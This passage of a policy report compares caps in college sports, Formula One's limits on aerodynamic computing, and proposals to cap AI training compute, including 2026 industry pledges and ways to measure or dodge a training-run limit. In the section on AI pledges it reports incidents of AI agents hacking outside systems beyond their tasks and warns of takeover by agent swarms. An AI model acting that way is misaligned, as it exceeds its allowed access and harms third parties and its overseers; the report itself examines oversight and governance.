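A court-approved settlement resolves the claims of the people it covers. It does not change antitrust law, so the colleges still risk new suits over the cap and their other rules. The NCAA and the power conferences have therefore asked Congress for an exemption. House leaders scheduled one bill, the SCORE Act, and withdrew it three times.

The Senate passed a second bill, the Protect College Sports Act, by 77 votes to 22 on September 28, 2026, according to NPR's *The Senate passes the Protect College Sports Act* (2026). The bill would protect national rules on athletes' pay, eligibility, transfers and agents from antitrust suits, according to the Knight Commission's summary of the August version, *Protect College Sports Act of 2026 (S.4668)*.

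The Senate bill would also raise the cap to $48.8 million. The additional $27 million or so would go into a "retention pool" for keeping players at their current colleges. Supporters hope this will bring much of the outside money back under the cap. Like the NCAA's higher ceiling of 1956, a higher cap would leave less reason to cheat, but it would also limit spending much less.

Payments from associated entities would count toward the new cap, according to Duane Morris' *The Protect College Sports Act Clears the Senate*. Sponsors, clothing companies and media-rights firms would have to certify that the college was not the real source of an athlete's money. A college that had reached the cap could then no longer use a collective's payments to exceed it, provided the Commission knew about them.

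The bill also addresses one way that spending could shift into coaching. A college with more than $80 million in athletic revenue could not use money from outside its sports revenue and athletic donations to pay a coach more than $500,000, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). According to the committee's August summary, the cap would end with the settlement unless Congress voted to continue it.

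On December 5, 2026, the bill was still waiting for a vote in the House. House leaders had scheduled the vote for December 9 or later and planned to allow no amendments, so that the bill could go straight to the president. Passing it unamended would be difficult, according to Saunders (2026) in *The Senate's PCSA Gets a House Vote Next Week*. Republicans would probably have to win the opening procedural vote without Democrats and could lose only two of their own members, but 21 of them had signed a letter asking for changes to the section on conference realignment. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, did not support the bill in its current form, and the Congressional Black Caucus opposed it.

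Conference officials were hearing that the bill had a 40 to 60 percent chance of passing, while Saunders put it at 10 to 15 percent. If the bill does not become law by the end of the year, supporters will have to start again in a Congress with a new Democratic majority that wants to reshape the legislation, according to Law360's *Dem Takeover Points To Reset On College Sports Legislation*.

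## Formula One's cap on computing for car design

Formula One teams have limited the computing they use to design their cars since 2009. At first they enforced the limit themselves, but they quarreled within three years. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs the sport, then wrote the limit into its rules and still enforces it.

About ten teams build cars for the Formula One championship, and much of a car's speed depends on how air flows over its bodywork. Engineers study this flow by testing a scale model in a wind tunnel or by simulating the air on a computer, which is called computational fluid dynamics (CFD). Before the limits, teams competed on the size of their computers. In 2008 Renault was installing a system with 4,096 processor cores that could perform 36 trillion operations a second (36 teraflops), according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Leads Formula 1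 Supercomputer Championship*.

The FIA saw early on that capping either wind-tunnel testing or computational fluid dynamics (CFD) would push money into the other. One of its early plans would have allowed each team a single wind tunnel and 15 runs in an eight-hour day. The same plan included limits to stop teams from shifting those resources into CFD, according to a report on CFD Online.

### The agreement the teams policed themselves

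The teams formed the Formula One Teams' Association (FOTA) in 2008. In January 2009 its members signed an Aerodynamic Test Restrictions Agreement, according to *FOTA Heathrow meeting notes* (2009). Autosport reported that a team could trade wind-tunnel time for more computational fluid dynamics (CFD) at a fixed ratio, up to an overall limit, and that the teams planned to halve aerodynamic development again in 2010.

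A broader Resource Restriction Agreement followed later in 2009 and also covered budgets and staff. The teams negotiated it while the FIA's president, Max Mosley, was threatening to impose budget caps, according to Pitpass. The teams had responded by threatening to start a rival championship. So pressure from a regulator helped produce even this agreement, which the teams policed themselves.

In 2011 Red Bull was accused of overspending while winning the 2010 championship. The consulting firm Capgemini audited several teams, and the press reported discrepancies at Red Bull. Its team principal, Christian Horner, called the reports false (Autosport's *Red Bull rubbishes budget discrepancies suggestions*, 2011). FOTA's chairman, Martin Whitmarsh, said there was no evidence that any team had exceeded the limits (Autosport's *Whitmarsh sure Resource Restriction Agreement can be a success*).

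The teams had also accepted in principle an extension of the agreement to 2017, but they could not settle which spending it should cover, how long a period to review, or how to punish a team that overspent, according to Autosport's *RBR denies overspending in 2010* (2011). Motorsport.com's *F1 analysis* reported that the agreement was a private pact outside the FIA's rules and that Red Bull risked a lawsuit from its rivals.

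Autosport's *Ferrari and Red Bull Racing withdraw from FOTA* reported in December 2011 that the sport's two biggest spenders were leaving because of the dispute. Sauber and Toro Rosso, Red Bull's second team, also left. Ferrari and Red Bull said they still supported cost control. FOTA dissolved in 2014.

The accusations concerned Red Bull's total spending, not its computing. The CFD limit may have been easier to check, but it depended on the same association, which could not decide what to do with a member that broke the rules.

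### Counting in teraflops

The FIA put limits on wind tunnels and CFD into its sporting regulations for 2014. Under the teams' agreement, a team could have run its tunnel for 60 hours a week or used 40 teraflops of CFD. The new limit was 30 hours or 30 teraflops, or any mix that added up to 30, according to Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014*. A team that used 10 teraflops could run its tunnel for 20 hours a week. A team at the limit could use more of one method only by using less of the other.

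A teraflop normally measures speed, but here it measured use over an eight-week testing period. FIA's *2017 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2017) gives the formula:

teraflops used = (operations per cycle × clock speed in GHz × cores × seconds) / (604,800 × 8 × 1,000).

There are 604,800 seconds in a week, so the result is the average speed over eight weeks. By this formula, an allowance of 30 teraflops allows about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The example AI training run at the start of this report uses about 200,000 times as many.

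The formula used each chip's theoretical peak rather than the operations it actually performed. This made the count easy to check from a specification sheet, but it also gave teams a reason to look for chips that performed well relative to their theoretical peak.

### Chips that count for less

Before the FIA took over the limits, Rob Lewis described in High Power Media's *CFD* how a team could gain from a cap on theoretical computing power. If a manufacturer alters a chip so that its theoretical power falls by 25 percent but its real speed on CFD falls by only 5 percent, a team that buys it can do about 27 percent more simulation within the same allowance.

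The chipmaker AMD produced a chip of this kind around 2012, called "Fangio" like the racing driver. It was a standard server processor with a limited floating-point specification. Simon Williams, who heads aerodynamic software development at the Mercedes team, told AMD that the chip "was pushing the boundaries of the regulations".

Lewis wrote that teams were discarding good hardware to get chips that scored well under the rule, and that this was not saving them money. Teams also avoided some of the most useful methods, such as simulating how turbulence changes over time or letting software search for a better shape, because these used too much of the allowance. The cap shifted effort from computing itself to finding ways to use less of the computing that counted.

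The FIA tried to adjust the count for particular chips. The 2017 rules mention two generations of Intel processors with a feature called AVX, which lets a core do more operations in each cycle. If a team could prove to the auditor that it had switched AVX off, each core counted as four operations per cycle instead of eight.

The current rules, in FIA's *Section F* (2026), drop operations per cycle altogether:

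units used = cores × seconds × clock speed in GHz / 3,600.

One core running at 1 GHz for an hour uses one unit. Limiting a chip's arithmetic no longer reduces how much its use counts, so there is little reason to build another Fangio. Teams may not declare a clock speed below the manufacturer's standard speed. All the processors in a declared system must be of the same kind, and every team must be able to obtain the same specification, which rules out a chip made for only one team.

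Under this count, the best chip does the most useful work in each cycle. Williams said Mercedes gained 20 percent in efficiency when it replaced its old system with newer AMD processors, compared with a more usual gain of one or two percent. AMD also credits the change with halving the time between designs, which a 20 percent gain could not do alone. Still, the gain shows how much more simulation a team can run within a fixed allowance by replacing its hardware.

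Teams may currently run the solver, the program that calculates the airflow, only on ordinary processors (CPUs). The FIA plans to allow graphics processors (GPUs) from 2028. It will presumably need a new way to compare them with CPUs, since a GPU has many more cores and each is simpler.

### The limits in 2026

In 2021 the FIA separated the limits on wind-tunnel time and computing, so a team can no longer exchange tunnel time for computing. It also limits how many new car shapes a team can simulate. The year has six testing periods of eight to ten weeks. Each team's allowance depends on its place in the championship. The champion gets 70 percent of the base limit, and the share rises by five percentage points with each place, up to 115 percent for tenth place or lower and for new teams.

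| Allowance in each testing period | First place (70%) | Seventh place (100%) | Tenth or lower (115%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, in millions of units | 4.2 | 6 | 6.9 |
| New shapes to simulate | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Wind-tunnel runs | 224 | 320 | 368 |
| Hours with the wind on | 56 | 80 | 92 |
| Hours of tunnel occupancy | 280 | 400 | 460 |

A team in seventh place that simulates all 2,000 shapes can use an average of 3,000 units on each, which is one hour on 1,000 cores at 3 GHz. It can simulate fewer shapes in more detail, but it cannot buy more shapes or more units. If it spreads its computing evenly over eight weeks, it can run about 1,500 such cores continuously. That is little more than a third of the number Renault bought in 2008, though a modern core does much more work.

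Last year's final standings set the allowances for the first three periods, and the current standings set them for the rest of the year. McLaren, the 2025 champion, therefore began 2026 with the tightest limits, according to The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*. The bottom team's allowance was 25 percent larger than the top team's in 2021 and has been 64 percent larger since 2022.

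The sliding scale is designed to help weaker teams catch up, unlike an equal cap. Motor Sport Magazine's *Formula 1's new order* links the scale to the large spending gap between carmakers' teams and independents, which the pandemic made harder to sustain.

### What teams report and the FIA inspects

Each team tells the FIA which computers it uses for the solver, where they are, and the model, number and speed of their processors. Within 14 days of the end of each period, it reports its simulations and wind-tunnel runs in a fixed format. For at least two years, it must keep a record of the exact surface of every car it simulates, with enough data for an inspector to trace each result to a shape. In the tunnel, a camera takes a time-stamped picture at the start of each run. The FIA arranges independent inspections of both kinds of testing from time to time.

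Teams have built the limit into their daily work. Force India, for example, used software that tracked its computing and blocked new simulations when the team came too close to the limit, according to Digital Engineering 24/7.

Simulations of a Formula One car by a contractor, a related company or anyone else also count against a team's allowance if the team later receives the results. The NCAA's old scholarship rules were narrower and did not count what a wealthy supporter paid a player. Teams may not run CFD on their cars at all during two annual shutdowns, one of about two weeks in summer and one of nine days from December 24.

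A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from its later allowances. For example, a team that makes 325 tunnel runs when its limit is 320 can make only 270 in the next period. If later runs are worth as much as earlier ones, this penalty deters cheating as long as the FIA catches more than one case in ten. The FIA doesn't have to put a price on a simulation, because it deducts the penalty from the team's simulation allowance.

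These records would still miss a simulation run on an undeclared computer, although an inspector could ask how a team had designed a part with no tests on file. The rules also cover artificial intelligence only partly. The 2017 definition of restricted CFD did not include the processing of simulation results. The current definition does, and it explicitly covers machine learning based on those results. But the limit on computing still counts only the solver, so training an AI model on old simulations appears to use none of a team's units.

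The rules have grown longer as the FIA has closed such gaps. The 2014 limits took up a new four-page appendix, according to RaceFans, and the article that replaced it is 11 pages long.

### The cost cap and Red Bull's penalty

In 2021 the FIA added a cap on spending. Teams could spend $145 million that year on car design, manufacturing, testing and racing, with the limit falling by $5 million in each of the next two years, according to RaceFans' *Why the budget cap could be F1's next battleground* (2021). The cap excludes marketing, among other costs, but includes CFD computers. Lewis had suggested a financial cap as a better way to limit CFD, because it would encourage teams to buy the best-value hardware. Formula One now caps both computing and spending, so a team cannot freely spend what it saves on computing on other ways to make the car faster. There is still concern that investment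 in factories could escape the spending cap, according to Motor Sport Magazine's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?*.

Penalties range from a public reprimand to exclusion from the championship, and overspending by less than 5 percent counts as a minor breach, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2023). Williams was the first team to be fined. It paid $25,000 after missing the deadline for its 2021 accounts and reporting this to the FIA itself, according to Formula1.com's timeline.

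Red Bull's case was more serious. The team reported costs of £114.3 million for 2021, and the FIA found that it had wrongly left out or adjusted another £5.6 million, including some catering, bonuses and travel. That put it £1.86 million, or 1.6 percent, over the limit. The FIA acknowledged that the excess would have been 0.37 percent if Red Bull had claimed a tax credit correctly, according to Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty*.

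In October 2022 Red Bull accepted a settlement that fined it $7 million, roughly three times its overspend, and cut its aerodynamic testing allowance by 10 percent for a year. With such a cut, a champion entitled to 70 percent of the base limit would drop to 63 percent. Under the 2026 limits, that would mean 1,260 new shapes in each period instead of 1,400.

McLaren's chief executive, Zak Brown, had written to the FIA that a financial breach "constitutes cheating", according to Echo Live's *Red Bull fined €7m over breach of F1 financial rules*. Horner said that the alleged overspend had brought "zero benefit" on the track. The FIA found no evidence of bad faith. Red Bull avoided losing championship points by settling, according to Motor Sport Magazine's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing*, and its driver Max Verstappen kept his 2021 title.

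The FIA could impose this penalty without losing a major team, whereas the NCAA's only punishment in 1950 was expulsion, which its members would not vote for. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023 despite the cut in testing, but it already had an excellent car, so it is hard to judge whether the penalty was large enough. The penalty also came ten months after the season in question, a delay that matters less in a championship that starts again every year than it would in a race for a single decisive lead. Red Bull is still the only team the FIA has found to have overspent, according to Formula One History's *F1 Cost Cap*, which includes the review of 2024 spending.

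### Why the FIA could enforce a limit

The teams' agreement and the FIA's later rules limited the same activity among mostly the same teams, so the change of enforcer is probably an important reason why the FIA's limits lasted. Teams could leave FOTA and keep racing, but a team that rejects the FIA's rules cannot enter the championship, and there is no other competition of the same standing for a car built to those rules. The FIA can also demand records and send inspectors without first asking the other teams to agree on a punishment.

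The FIA's cap is easier to enforce because there are only about ten teams to watch and the cars race in public. The cap also covers an unusually narrow computing task, simulating the flow of air over a Formula One car. Engine simulations and work unrelated to the sport don't count toward the limit. Even for this one task, the FIA has had to change the unit it uses to measure computing, and it expects to revise the rules again for GPUs.

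## What AI companies pledged in 2026, who is outside, and what could hold members in

The FIA can enforce a limit on computing because Formula One teams have nowhere else to race. AI companies had no such governing body in 2026, when several began publicly calling for slower development. In under six months, Anthropic went from asking for the option to slow down to delaying one of its own models, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. None of these pledges limited how much computing power a company could use.

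### The calls to slow down

On June 4, Anthropic made its first call for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. It wanted society and alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) to have time to catch up, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025 because AI systems were doing more and more of the work, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic warned that this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

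Anthropic's condition for a pause is demanding because several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, would all have to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. The company also said such an agreement would be fragile because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that secretly kept going while the others paused might take the lead, according to 龙玥, in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This is the temptation to cheat in the raffle model, combined with a low chance of getting caught.

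In July, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research, but they did not ask for a slowdown. Eight of the first 20 people listed worked at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at the startup Thinking Machines. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among them.

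A chief scientist's signature does not bind the company, but it may affect what rivals expect. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether labs race depends on expectations when danger is in the middle range, so a public statement could help there even without a penalty.

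Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

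Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

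Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh noted that the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported a slowdown that month. But a cap would be part of the second step, which no company can take alone.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

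The text is two pages long, including the signatures, and calls for four layers of controls. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

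Nothing in these four layers limits compute, the size of a training run or the speed of development. A company could double its training compute every few months and still comply, provided its monitoring and audits kept up. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A cap would instead require a shared limit that each company keeps because the others do.

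The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This is the part of the Accord most like the NCAA, where rivals write rules for one another. The companies could in principle use the meetings to discuss a cap, but the Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

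There was already reason to doubt that self-policing would be enough. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. The Accord's second layer, an internal team, helps little if executives ignore it. The outside auditor and the board committee might catch problems that executives dismiss, but the company chooses the auditor, who reports to the company's own board. The FIA, by contrast, arranges inspections of Formula One teams itself and can punish any violations it finds.

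The companies have at least been disclosing incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Under the NCAA's Sanity Code, the colleges that answered the association's questionnaire truthfully were the ones that faced expulsion. If AI companies likewise suffer for reporting incidents, and those that stay quiet do not, fewer will report them.

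### Fourteen days and six weeks

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined possible legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary steps, including two delays. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company had also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

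The 14-day wait is an unusual input cap because the input it restricts is the newest model itself, used as a researcher. Colleges similarly once kept freshmen off their varsity football teams. During the wait, customers and Anthropic's safety researchers can still use the model.

A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. Suppose a lab could make no progress on its next model without the latest one. A 14-day wait would then lengthen a 120-day development cycle by 12 percent and a 30-day cycle by 47 percent. The real effect is smaller, because the lab can keep using the previous model during the wait.

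Lifland (2026) estimates the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. He compares Anthropic's 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests requiring by law.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
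| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They are also generous, because the estimate for the longer wait assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, while Anthropic's pledge covers only models that advance the frontier. Anthropic decides which models those are and when their training has ended, but the evaluators it has begun to let in could check both decisions, which makes the pledge easier to verify than most.

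The six-week delay looks larger but may do less to slow AI. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up almost half of its lead. Yet Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company did not stop its other research. A lab that puts off a big training run can use the same chips for experiments and start the run later with better methods, which would be displacement within a single company.

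Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. After the September essay, he compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50 when he should stop. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the driver's proposed speed from 50 to 85.

Lifland also wants a far longer slowdown, but he welcomes the 14-day wait as practice. He would rather cap the compute labs use for AI research than block individual models that reach dangerous capabilities before their safeguards are ready.

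### A forum without penalties

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing the labs have to an NCAA. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the nonprofit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes safety practices and supports research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models.

The Forum's members compete with one another, as the NCAA's do, but they have not given it the NCAA's powers. It cannot cap a member's training, demand its records or fine it. A company that left would lose some shared information and perhaps some goodwill.

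The Forum's membership also differs from the Accord's. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, and xAI and Nvidia signed it but were not among the Forum's first six members. Before any of these companies could vote on a cap, they would have to decide which of them gets a vote. Nvidia sells chips to the others and would lose sales under a cap. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to labs and also develop models.

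Embedded evaluators could do part of the job of an enforcement staff. In his September essay, Amodei suggests METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work inside a bank. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their power. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can restrict what the bank does. An evaluator invited by a lab can report a broken promise but cannot punish it. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier lab, which would at least stop a company from sending them away.

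### What a lab would lose by leaving

An agreement to cap compute would need a way to deter labs from leaving, because they don't depend on each other as NCAA colleges do. A college that left the NCAA would need opponents, a schedule and a championship to play for. An AI lab can sell its models without its rivals' cooperation, so it could leave the agreement and keep its chips, staff and customers. It might also gain some customers from the labs that stayed.

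Control over the supply of chips is the most promising candidate for holding members in. Frontier labs keep buying new chips, and only a few companies can supply them. Nvidia could refuse to sell to a lab that broke a cap, but it profits from every chip the labs buy, and the Accord does not call for it to turn anyone away. Google designs its own chips, so it would have less to fear than a lab that depends on Nvidia. A refusal would also take effect slowly, because the lab could go on training with the chips it already had.

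A cloud company, which rents out computing, can act faster because it knows roughly how much each customer uses and can cut off the supply within hours. Labs that own their data centers would escape this pressure. Google would also have a conflict of interest because it rents computing to Anthropic while competing with it, and Anthropic would hardly want Google to decide whether it had broken the rules.

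The US government could refuse to buy from a lab that exceeded a cap. That would work only if the government wanted a cap, and Trump has told the companies to police themselves. The government can also use contracts to pressure labs to be less cautious. In early 2026 the Defense Department moved to cut Anthropic off because the company would not drop certain limits on military use of its models.

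Insurers might demand audits before covering a lab, especially if courts made labs pay for the harm their models caused. Amodei wants new safety laws to leave existing liability in place, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit by complying with them. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability is not enough on its own. Insurance would not be enough either. The largest labs could probably manage without it, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe, so premiums would reflect the risk of ordinary accidents much better than the danger that a cap is meant to reduce.

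Amodei puts more faith in employees and customers. His strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top," is for a lab to show that a responsible practice is possible, so that competition pushes the others to copy it. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies that lost out why. After a few such conversations, he writes, they almost always become much more interested in the practice.

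This strategy may work well for practices that cost little. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about what matters in recruiting. He also objects that Anthropic has to race toward more powerful AI to lead the race to the top, which encourages other companies to speed up too. A compute cap would be a hard test of the strategy because, although customers may prefer a lab with fewer accidents, many would leave it for one with a better model.

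The strongest way to keep labs in would be a law that lets a government stop a lab from training or releasing a model. The government would then have roughly the FIA's role. Amodei's outline includes such a power, with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland also supports such a power, although he expects disputes over individual models because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

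### Developers who would not be bound

Members of any American agreement would have to worry about developers outside it. The most important are Chinese companies, which also make the best open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw the copies. By late 2026 these Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones.

However gently the members slow down, they can delay the frontier only by as much as that lead before outsiders catch up. Suppose outsiders are six months behind and continue at full speed while the members drop to half speed. The outsiders catch up after 12 months. By then the members have made six months' worth of progress, so they have delayed the frontier by six months. If the members slow by only 10 percent, the outsiders need five years to catch up, but the total delay is still six months.

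By this arithmetic, a 60-to-90-day waiting period that applied only to American labs could use up much of their lead by the time AI was able to do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing.

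The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that outsiders go just as fast whatever the leaders do. Outsiders learn from the leaders' published methods and from their models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did. Limits on chip exports could also slow them.

The Council on Foreign Relations treats the danger of losing ground as a reason the AI race cannot slow down. Amodei accepts part of that argument. He rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. But according to Mowshowitz, he also thinks the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. An agreement among American labs could therefore be useful for a delay of a few months, but a much longer delay would need China's cooperation.

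New companies are another problem, because a cap that covered only named companies would not apply to them. A football program takes years to build, but researchers who leave a lab take their knowledge with them and need only money and chips to start another. Schulman's signature suggests that some founders and early employees of new labs would be sympathetic to a cap, but Thinking Machines did not sign the Accord.

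Smaller labs also object to rules they had no part in writing. In August 2026 the US government was keeping its rulebook for testing AI models private, although it had reviewed the testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics warned the government might be deciding who got a head start. Unaffiliated labs would have even more reason to object if their largest competitors set a compute cap in private.

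### The charge of self-interest

Sacks made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Regulatory capture means that an industry or its leading firms shape regulation to suit themselves. According to 龙玥, after Anthropic's call in June, other critics accused the company of exaggerating the risks to hold back competitors, especially developers of open models. One market commentator summed up Anthropic's message as asking to stay ahead while everyone else stopped.

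Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and a reputation for caution may well help to sell its shares. When it published the June post, the company was worth nearly $1 trillion and was preparing to go public. Basu reported that its leaked September prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei's second essay came out less than two weeks after the shares began trading.

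Amodei replies that Anthropic has warned about these risks and supported regulation for years, even when this drew accusations of hype or regulatory capture. He also points to times when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His legislative outline is better evidence of his motives than his own account, because it would put evaluators inside Anthropic as well as its rivals, let states pass stricter laws and keep the company open to lawsuits. A company looking only for protection would probably have asked Congress to override the states.

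Motives may also differ within a single company. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, observed that an AI lab has marketers and lawyers, researchers who want to build the next model, and people who sincerely worry about the future.

Whether a rule protects the leading labs depends more on its design than on their sincerity. Required safety testing would favor them because it has large fixed costs. A $50 million annual program would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but half at one that earns $100 million. An equal ceiling on research compute would favor small labs, because it would restrict only the largest ones. In the raffle model, too, the stronger rival usually loses from an equal cap. Cutting every lab's compute by the same percentage would be better for the leaders, since they would stay ahead.

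So the charge of regulatory capture is stronger against expensive testing rules or equal percentage cuts than against a single ceiling for everyone. The Accord's audits do not yet burden outsiders, because only the six signatories have promised to carry them out. Outsiders would bear that burden if Congress required the audits for every developer, whatever its size.

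## How a compute cap could be written and measured

The NCAA could limit football teams with a single number because everyone agreed on what a scholarship was. Labs that wanted to cap compute would first have to choose what to measure. They could measure the number of operations in one training run, the number of chips a lab owns, the number it uses, or the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research.

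| What the cap counts | What a lab declares | Who could check | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in one training run | The model's size, its training data, and the chips and days it took | An auditor with the training records, or the cloud company if the lab rents | Any number of runs below the limit, experiments, making training data |
| Chips owned | How many of each type, and where they are | Chipmakers, from sales records, and inspectors who visit the sites | Rented chips, and how the lab uses its own |
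| Chips used | Hours of work by each type of chip, whoever owns it | Cloud companies, from their bills, and power companies, from their meters | The choice between research and customers |
| Share spent on capabilities research | All chip-hours, sorted by purpose | An auditor with access to the lab's internal records | Growth in the lab's total compute |

Compute comes in measurable amounts, and only a few companies have much of it, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Talent and ideas would be harder to cap because they are difficult to measure and more widely spread.

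### Two ways to count a training run

An engineer can estimate the size of a training run from the model or from the hardware. The first method uses a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. For each token it reads, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. A model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 52 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 5.2 × 10¹³, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

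The second method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve (their utilization) and the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a lab trains on 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. The chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another, so their utilization is 40 percent. Over 90 days the run takes

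100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so they pass 10²⁶ after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The two methods rely on different records, so an auditor can check one against the other. If the lab reported only 26 trillion tokens, the first method would give half as many FLOP as the second, and the lab would have to explain what its chips had been doing the rest of the time.

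Both methods need some agreed rules. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the first method should count only those. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token needs a tenth of the arithmetic of one that uses them all. The second method needs a rule for counting operations on less precise numbers, because a chip like the H100 can do about twice as many of those a second. Utilization is also open to dispute. If the lab claimed 30 percent instead of 40, its total would fall to 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Formula One avoids that dispute by leaving utilization out of its unit.

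Defining a training run is harder than measuring its compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several ways to stay below a limit on training compute, including training a finished model further, using one model to teach another, and enlarging an existing model. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a lab could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, use the same amount to improve it, and call the second stage a separate run. The cap would have to cover the total compute from every stage, and probably the compute used to train any earlier model that the new one learned from.

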